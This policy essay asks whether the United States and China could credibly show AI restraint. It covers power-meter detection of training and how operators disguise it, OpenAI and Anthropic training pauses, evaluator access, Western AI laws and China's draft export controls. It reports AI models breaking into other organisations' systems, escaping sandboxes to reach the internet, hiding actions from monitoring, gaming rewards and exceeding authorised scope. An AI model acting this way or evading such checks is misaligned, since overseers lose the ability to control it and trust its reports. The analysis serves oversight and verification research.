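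Monitoring might eventually let the United States relax its export controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they could replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. The forum essay *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a deal to replace the unilateral controls with rules that bind both countries equally. Equal terms are essential, because monitoring only Chinese data centres would further limit China without any concession by the United States, such as accepting monitors in Virginia and Texas.

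### What could a rival check today?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: finding the computers, confirming that known computers are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are genuine.

A government can do much of the first task from space, without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a container 12 metres long. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre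 above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the sites that matter most are large enough to see, at least for now. But these estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. They think tracing sales would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each.

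The second task is harder because training looks much like ordinary use from outside, but electricity use can help tell them apart. During training, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm in readings from an ordinary power meter, even when the rhythm drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

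They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle by an extreme amount. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, an operator who used this trick needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model, so a country could still cheat but would get much less out of its chips.

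False alarms would cause trouble between two suspicious governments. The false-alarm rate was 0.1 per cent for a day of observation, so inspectors watching 100 honest data centres would wrongly suspect one about every ten days. Other machines with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm. The governments would need a way to settle such cases before anyone made an accusation.

These results come from a computer model of a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a real H200, including training hidden among ordinary requests, but a whole data centre is much noisier than one chip. Earlier methods mostly used data from the operator's own equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that these methods identified training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested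 them against deliberate disguise. Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which a similar method's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. A rival would also have little reason to trust the operator's equipment, so it would need its own meter on the site, and letting foreigners install and guard one would itself be a sign of good faith.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress, but that the human layers could start with little preparation. A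 frontier model has many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

A government that wanted to be believed could pass a law allowing its scientists to report violations to foreign inspectors. This would be persuasive because neither Washington nor Beijing would find it easy to do. A secret programme could still lower the risk of being reported by using a smaller and more loyal group, and it would need even fewer people if AI systems did the engineering.

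Military sites are the hardest case for all these methods. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting monitoring devices in some government and military data centres as well as commercial ones. If the devices recorded nearly everything a site did, its owner could show that no large unreported training run had taken place there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would put the monitor on the connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors need not touch every chip, but the design is still schematic. Barnett doubts that states would open their sensitive sites. Even an honest state would have to prove that it had no secret programme.

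One crude method, which needs no new technology, is for a government to switch off its chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Barnett considers this a last resort because the country would lose everything the chips could earn, but that loss would help the government prove its sincerity. It could start with one of its largest data centres. A foreign government can already confirm that a large site exists and, if invited in, that it is switched off, but it cannot yet confirm with confidence that a working data centre is not training a forbidden model.

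### Why convincing restraint could still fail

When a laboratory stops developing a model, observers may suspect a simpler reason than fear of the technology, such as disappointing results or a lack of money. If Beijing announced a ceiling on training, many American officials would suspect it of presenting its chip shortage as restraint. A state can reduce this doubt by first showing that it could have continued, for example by letting outsiders test the model it is about to withhold. But the test would also show the rival how far behind it is, which could lead it to work faster. Restraint can also look like weakness. If a government slows its laboratories after protests at home, its rival may wait for further concessions instead of making any of its own.

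The Soviet response to President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons shows what can happen when a rival cannot verify restraint. On 25 November 1969 Nixon ended the American offensive programme but kept defensive research, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by then, as Tucker and Mahan (2009) write in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, so he gave up a real military capability. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts that Soviet leaders still approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed a treaty that banned such weapons but included no on-site inspections. Moscow could not confirm that the American offensive programme had ended,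 and the remaining defensive research gave it grounds for doubt. By the account of the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff, a double agent working for the FBI and CIA also fed Moscow false reports that the offensive programme continued in secret. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway, but these reports gave them a reason to disbelieve Nixon's statement, which was true.

People also tend to discount a proposal because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) ran three studies of this in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli-authored peace plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower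 when they thought it came from the other side. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" also saw a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish "doves" did not. The third study examined how far people devalue a proposal because they interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposes them.

In the first study only the supposed author changed, so careful drafting is unlikely to remove the effect. A ceiling that met all seven conditions might still be less convincing in Beijing because it came from Washington, and a Chinese one would probably fare no better in Congress. The difference between hawks and doves suggests that responses would also vary within each government. The participants were ordinary citizens judging peace plans, though, and officials may respond differently to an act than to an offer. Shutting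 down a data centre doesn't require anyone to accept a proposal, but people may still argue about why it was done.

The discounting may be rational. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. A Chinese official who can't tell how much the United States would give up under a ceiling may sensibly assume it would give up little. An estimate by engineers he trusts would help him more than another American speech.

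If Beijing warmly praised an American ceiling, some Americans might conclude that their government had given away too much. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews' opinion of a concession offered by their own side depended on whether they read that the other side had accepted or rejected it. Chinese officials who believed in the ceiling might help it more by saying little, but Washington would then find it hard to tell whether they believed in it.

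## Has any Western measure met these conditions?

No Western measure has met all seven conditions. A government ceiling on AI training would come closest, but no Western government has imposed one. Beijing has had only smaller measures to judge: pauses and promises by OpenAI and Anthropic, laws in Europe and some American states, and a voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it costs | Who can check it | Enforcement |
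|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | OpenAI | 25 days without some training | OpenAI and reviewers it invites | OpenAI decided when to resume |
| Anthropic's training pause | Anthropic | Several weeks without higher-risk training | Anthropic and reviewers it invites | Anthropic decided when to resume |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that choose to admit them | Staff time and some secrecy | The evaluators, within agreed limits | By agreement with each company |
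| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Testing, documentation, fines of up to 3% of turnover | European Commission | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety plans, incident reports, penalties of up to $1 million | State officials | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar duties | State officials | Starts in January 2027 |
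| White House accord | Companies that signed | Working with an outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor or evaluator | None |

None of these measures stops a government from building military AI. The European law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American states have no authority over federal projects, and the companies' pauses applied to their own training and testing.

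### The training pauses

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's first pause. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, which was 38 days after it had announced the attack on Hugging Face.

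The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October.

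The two pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifth of the American lead if that lead is four months. Even that overstates the sacrifice, because other research continued during the first pause. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It does say that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Continually giving up that computing power is better evidence of concern than a two-week stop, though outsiders can't easily confirm that OpenAI is still doing so.

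A company that cared only about money might have done much the same. Its agents had attacked another business, so it faced lawsuits, and its customers had reason to worry. Money alone is a weaker explanation for how OpenAI treated its model Astra. On 7 August the company delayed work on Astra because of what it might be able to do in a cyberattack, although Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier laboratory has slowed one of its own models for that reason. The delay was short, however. By 1 September OpenAI was promising to release Astra soon, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

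Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up income by shelving it, which counts against a purely commercial motive, but a model that exceeds its limits would also be hard to sell. OpenAI still had the model, so the decision did little to reduce American capabilities.

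Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, while its engineers built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape. Most of this training had resumed when the post was published. Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause.

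The same post describes earlier steps that are better evidence of Anthropic's motives. In February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because it had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the engineers' reassignment alongside the summer pause, but by Anthropic's account most of the teams had finished by early summer, before the incidents became public.

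Anthropic took these steps before the scandal, so they were not a response to it. But much of this work would have been worth doing even for a company with no fear of losing control of AI, because a model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product and a company whose weights are stolen loses its main asset. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for most of this work, though the company says it plans to work with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, on an independent review of the incidents.

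OpenAI has let outsiders examine its internal systems more closely. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Officials in Beijing have less access than these reviewers and cannot verify the fixes themselves.

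### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control. This commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous abilities, and was firmer than anything Anthropic did that summer. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, and under the revised policy it no longer commits to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

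Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones. This is Amodei's argument about America's lead applied to a single company. It is reasonable, but it fails the fourth condition, because Anthropic's restraint now depends on how far behind its rivals are. Chinese readers will recognise the idea that the Americans will be careful once everyone else is far enough behind.

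The revision also shows how little the original promise bound Anthropic, which released itself by publishing a new version of its own document. To its credit, it did so openly. Still, anyone in Beijing who had taken the old policy as proof of sincerity would have had to reconsider within a few years.

When a company drops a safety commitment as it becomes expensive, its behavior fits the charge that its motive is commercial, even if its managers actually came to believe that a lone pause would achieve nothing. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. Anthropic's later conduct is weak evidence against a commercial motive. It paused some training in the summer and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks in the autumn, though it had not unconditionally pledged to do either. Both steps cost much less than an indefinite pause would have.

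### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. These promises are directly relevant to whether anyone can check the companies' restraint.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and with the consulting firm Accenture. More than 100 researchers and others in the field had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September that called for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet the second requirement. Tom's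 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them source code, training data, unfinished models and talks with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It must also approve in advance which models, documents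 and researchers Transluce can access. Apollo's work will last four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz thinks the partners are credible and is glad that OpenAI is doing this at all. But he concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's commitment, and notes that it now cites its weaker promises under the White House accord instead.

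Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, that would weaken the part of verification that relies on employees, whatever the reason for the firings.

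Even full access has limits. Researchers from METR and another organisation had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Neither company has named a Chinese evaluator, so Beijing would have to rely on reports published by Western ones. One of these, METR, has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which gives foreign readers some reason to believe its favourable findings too. But METR can report only on companies that give it access, so it cannot tell Beijing whether a government laboratory is doing the work that a company has paused.

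### The European and state laws

The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers than any American measure in the table. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. An official code of practice for these developers lists loss of control among the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines.

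Crossing the threshold triggers duties, but a developer that performs them may train a model as large as it likes. The Act also fails the first condition, because it binds American and Chinese developers who offer their models in Europe as well as European ones. A Chinese critic can hardly call it containment, since it falls at least as heavily on American companies. But few of the leading developers are European, so Europe can express concern this way while giving up little of its own power.

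Some American states regulate domestic AI companies. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. The law applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. An Illinois law provides for audits, without which state officials depend largely on what companies choose to report. None of these laws limits how powerful a model a company may train.

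California has gone further in court than in its AI law. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change how OpenAI trains its models would matter far more.

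No court has ruled on California's suit against OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is acting against a leading company on its own territory, at some risk to an industry it taxes, and is demanding nothing of China. In those respects the lawsuit is the best example so far. It is weaker evidence that Californian officials fear runaway AI. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's lawyers reject "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and call the attack entirely foreseeable, given how carelessly OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous. They treat OpenAI much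 as they might treat a chemical company that let its tanks leak, so a state that had never worried about superintelligence could have brought the same case.

A trial might make OpenAI's internal documents public, so Chinese officials could read them. Those documents would be a better check on the company than its own blog posts.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed a voluntary accord that Trump presented at the White House on 29 September. They promised, among other things, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not require them to slow down, and the government cannot legally enforce it. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI says its evaluator programme supports the commitments it made in the accord.

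The accord fits Trump's refusal to slow AI. CNBC reports that he has since praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will not interfere with their companies, because he does not want to hold back an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. If he feared losing control of AI, he would have had good reason to do more after that summer's incidents.

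Many of the industry's employees disagree with him. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked for greater coordination on the pace of AI development, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it. The letter doesn't bind anyone. But AI employees often own shares in their companies, and a slowdown could make those shares less valuable, so signing it counts against the charge that these particular people are feigning their fear. It isn't evidence about the motives of officials in Washington, who did not sign.

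### Companies and governments

When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, it "voluntarily informed the administration", a White House official told Axios. The government had not ordered the delay, so an observer in Beijing can infer little from it about what the US government fears. If a company in OpenAI's position had a 50 per cent chance of pausing whether or not the president feared AI, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and an observer who gave fear a 20 per cent probability before the pause should still give it 20 per cent afterwards.

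The pause would be evidence about the government if officials had ordered it, compensated OpenAI for it or made the company's competitors pause too. They did none of these things in public. They can't claim that Washington is unable to interfere with frontier models, because in June it had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest ones. It acted quickly to limit who abroad could use a model, but left the response mostly to the companies when American models attacked other people's computers. This may have an innocent explanation, since officials often find it easier to limit access than to supervise research. But the difference supports Chinese critics better than most of the evidence they cite.

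Chinese readers may also make the opposite mistake and credit Washington with restraint that only a company has shown. Military analysts who treat an American laboratory's abilities as part of American state power might also treat its caution as state policy. Americans could make this kind of inference about China somewhat more safely, because Beijing has more control over its companies. If DeepSeek stopped training for two months, Americans could reasonably suspect that officials had at least approved, though they would still need to rule out a shortage of chips.

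### Has China noticed?

The Chinese replies to Amodei's September essay dealt with what he wanted from others and hardly mentioned the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in August. Chinese officials did notice the danger, and both the internet regulator and the drafters of the safety framework warned about it in September. But there was little comment on whether the pauses were evidence that the Americans believed in the danger too.

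So self-restraint has hardly been tested as a way to change Chinese minds. Chinese commentators may have been silent about the pauses because they didn't notice them, not because they found them unconvincing. OpenAI and Anthropic described the pauses in long technical posts that were mostly about security, and a two-week stop is easy to miss. The European and state laws are an even poorer test, because none of them slows the American government down.

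The timing was also bad. Within weeks of the August pauses, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation and Amodei had asked for a tighter chip ban. In November, Anthropic was putting off its next big training run while the Commerce Department was moving to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. Chinese officials would naturally have paid more attention to the actions that affected China than to the pauses and the delay.

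## What do China's own AI export controls and its talks with Washington show?

On 16 October 2026, a month after the Global Times attacked Amodei's essay, the Chinese government proposed export controls on Chinese AI. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said one aim was to ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). American officials never gave that reason for their chip rules. Three weeks earlier, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, so both were restricting technology while discussing safety with each other.

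### What Beijing proposes to control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry, proposes 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

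One of the bans covers AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection. Another covers models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. A third covers high-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The entry that matters most to AI companies concerns the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

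- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights.
- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are already large enough to meet the first condition, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). That article implies a large model would need a licence only if its developer had also trained it on "important data", a category below core data. But Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate entry, so on their reading a model's size alone would be enough to require a licence.

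The exemptions are broad. Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, falls outside the controls. For everything else, the treatment depends on how the technology reaches foreigners, as the spokesperson explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). A Chinese company with a 3-trillion-parameter model would face these rules:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
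|---|---|
| They use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for software) | No licence |
| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The company installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence |

With an automatic licence, a company could "basically" export as soon as it had reported the export. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control China's open-source AI. The ministry hasn't published enough detail to tell.

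### Fear, or an industry worth guarding?

The ban on exporting malicious-code technology is the best evidence that the drafters are afraid of some AI systems. According to Colville, the banned cybersecurity systems include ones that can escape from test environments and copy themselves, abilities that also worry Amodei. Fear of such systems would explain a ban on selling them abroad, but so would a wish to keep cyberweapons for China's own use. The ban also lets laboratories in China go on building these systems, so it does not prevent one from escaping there.

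Fear of dangerous exports explains the entry on large models less well. A top-ten ranking compares models with their competitors, so the number in the top ten would stay the same even if every frontier model became twice as dangerous. According to The Straits Times, the rankings also cover usage and safety. A government worried only about dangerous exports would have no reason to hold back models because they are popular or among the safest.

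In answers that the technology site IT之家 reprinted, the ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This would make sense for a government protecting a lead, but a frightened government might do it too, because withholding a technology achieves little if foreigners can get it elsewhere.

The licensing rules are the hardest part to attribute to fear. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model through an API, so exempting API access is defensible on safety grounds. But nobody can recall published weights, and anyone can download them, including the "non-state actors" the spokesperson warned about. Under the draft, publishing a model's weights would need only an automatic licence, while installing the same model for one foreign bank would need an ordinary one. These rules suit a government that wants Chinese models to spread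 but also wants a say in who acquires the technology privately.

Chinese analysts told the Global Times that the update to the export control catalogue was necessary for national security and for "preventing the outflow of core technologies" (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the catalogue, which in recent years has mostly listed ways of processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, as a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies". Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

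The proposal therefore gives about as little evidence of a fear of losing control of AI as the American chip rules do. Both limit what foreigners can get but let domestic laboratories build what they like. Chinese companies would lose foreign business, but that is no better evidence of such fear than American chipmakers' lost sales are.

Calling the ministry's phrase about human control a pretext would be too harsh, as harsh on Beijing as the Global Times was on Amodei. The charge would have more support than the one Chinese critics make against the American rules of 2022, which never mentioned human control. But the ministry also cited national security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and a government can want both to guard an industry and to prevent cyberattacks. Chinese officials who want their own controls read this way have reason to accept that Washington's motives can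 be mixed too.

### How the two countries' controls differ

The Chinese draft names no country, unlike the American rule of 2022, which singled out China. The ministry says the measures are not aimed at any particular country, region or entity, and a buyer in Moscow would need the same licence as one in San Francisco. Officials can still discriminate between destinations, and exporters already have to tell the ministry where the technology is going, who will receive it and what it is for.

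China's critics and defenders may also point out that Beijing is withholding only China's own technology. Washington mostly withholds American technology too, so the more important difference is between chips and model weights. A shortage of chips slows all of a Chinese laboratory's work. A Chinese model's weights are a finished product, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models, so Beijing's controls would hardly slow them and are a poor way to contain the United States. Thorbecke thinks a real cut-off would most harm start-ups and research institutions around the world that rely on Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley.

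American officials also refuse licences for the most powerful chips by default, whereas the Chinese ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. The draft is milder than what regulators discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July, when they considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the exemption for online access could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad.

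The ministry's earlier statements are harder to reconcile with the draft. In January 2025 it said it "firmly opposes" the Biden administration's new controls on AI chips and model parameters, according to Xinhua's *Ministry* (2025). That September, when Washington added Chinese companies to the Entity List, the ministry accused it of bullying "under the pretext of safeguarding international order and national security". In October 2026 the ministry cited national security to justify its own controls on model weights, and said that all major economies control such exports and that China had followed international practice.

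The ministry can still make part of its old complaint. In 2025 it also objected that Washington was extending its jurisdiction abroad and interfering with other countries' normal trade with China, whereas the October draft covers technology leaving China. But after citing other countries' controls as a model, the ministry can no longer easily argue that restricting AI exports for security reasons is inherently a pretext. It would have to object to how far particular American rules go.

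### After the consultation

The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. On 1 December the law firm Yulchon wrote that the final scope was undecided (*China Moves To Expand Export Controls*, 2026). On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal.

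Companies may have to wait some time, since even a small revision in 2025, which added battery cathode technology, took about six months. For a larger one, the ministry published the draft in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. In between, it narrowed or clarified some entries on frontier technology after hearing from industry, according to the law firm Han Kun in *因时而变* (2024). The 2023 catalogue had 134 entries, down from 164 in the 2020 version, so the new AI entries may shrink too.

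One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them to foreigners or let a foreign owner take control of them, even if the deal was already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks officials are gathering data before they decide what to license. Chinese companies have to comply in the meantime, though the list may still change.

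Beijing has also gone ahead with separate controls on robots. From 29 December exporters will need licences for certain walking and wheeled robots weighing more than 65 kilograms, for robot joints, and for software that includes systems for training AI models, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). The ministry cited national security and classed the robots as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Two months earlier Xie Hui, of the Foreign Ministry's think tank, had objected to Western reports that treated China's humanoid robots as a military threat. She accepted that the technology has military uses, so the new rule doesn't contradict her. But her own government is now restricting a technology because of how it could be used, before anyone has shown that a buyer means harm, which is close to the reasoning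 she criticised.

### Sharing AI on Beijing's terms

China had spent the summer promising to share its AI. On 17 July, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping offered to help other countries develop the technology, promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of people in developing countries. Nearly 30 countries joined a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing hopes will become a platform for cooperation and standards across the developing world, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026).

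The October draft connects this offer to the controls. The Commerce Ministry promised "more convenience and support" for exports that the organisation's members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. China can therefore restrict exports generally while easing them for countries that join. This doesn't make the offer insincere, and a poor country that receives a good model benefits whatever Beijing's reasons. But Beijing's own Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and a Chinese-led organisation that gives its members easier access to Chinese technology somewhat resembles one.

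Beijing also has a commercial interest in sharing. Tan notes that countries that adopt Chinese models may also buy Chinese chips, cloud services and computing equipment. In June, China's semiconductor exports were worth 122 per cent more than a year earlier. Chinese scholars who suspect a profit motive behind Anthropic's safety proposals could easily suspect one behind China's sharing too.

The offer is also little evidence of whether China's government fears losing control of AI. A government with that fear might still share the technology, but it would probably ask recipients to test the models and keep them under control. The ministry mentioned no such condition in its promise to members, and the United States attached none when it allowed Chinese companies to buy H200 chips.

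### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The talks between the two governments have produced more than one might expect from the rhetoric, though few of the results are precise.

| Date | Result | Basis | US chip limits at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva | Each side's own account | Rules of 2022 and 2023 in force |
| November 2024 | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written statement | Still in force |
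| September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet | H200 sales possible by licence, stronger chips presumed refused |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans to stay involved in military decisions | Scott Bessent's account | Still in force |

In Geneva the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions, and by one press account it refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the chip controls. Six months later, with the controls still in place, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing had either dropped its condition or never meant it to cover nuclear weapons. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing, since few generals want a computer to make that decision and neither side can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance.

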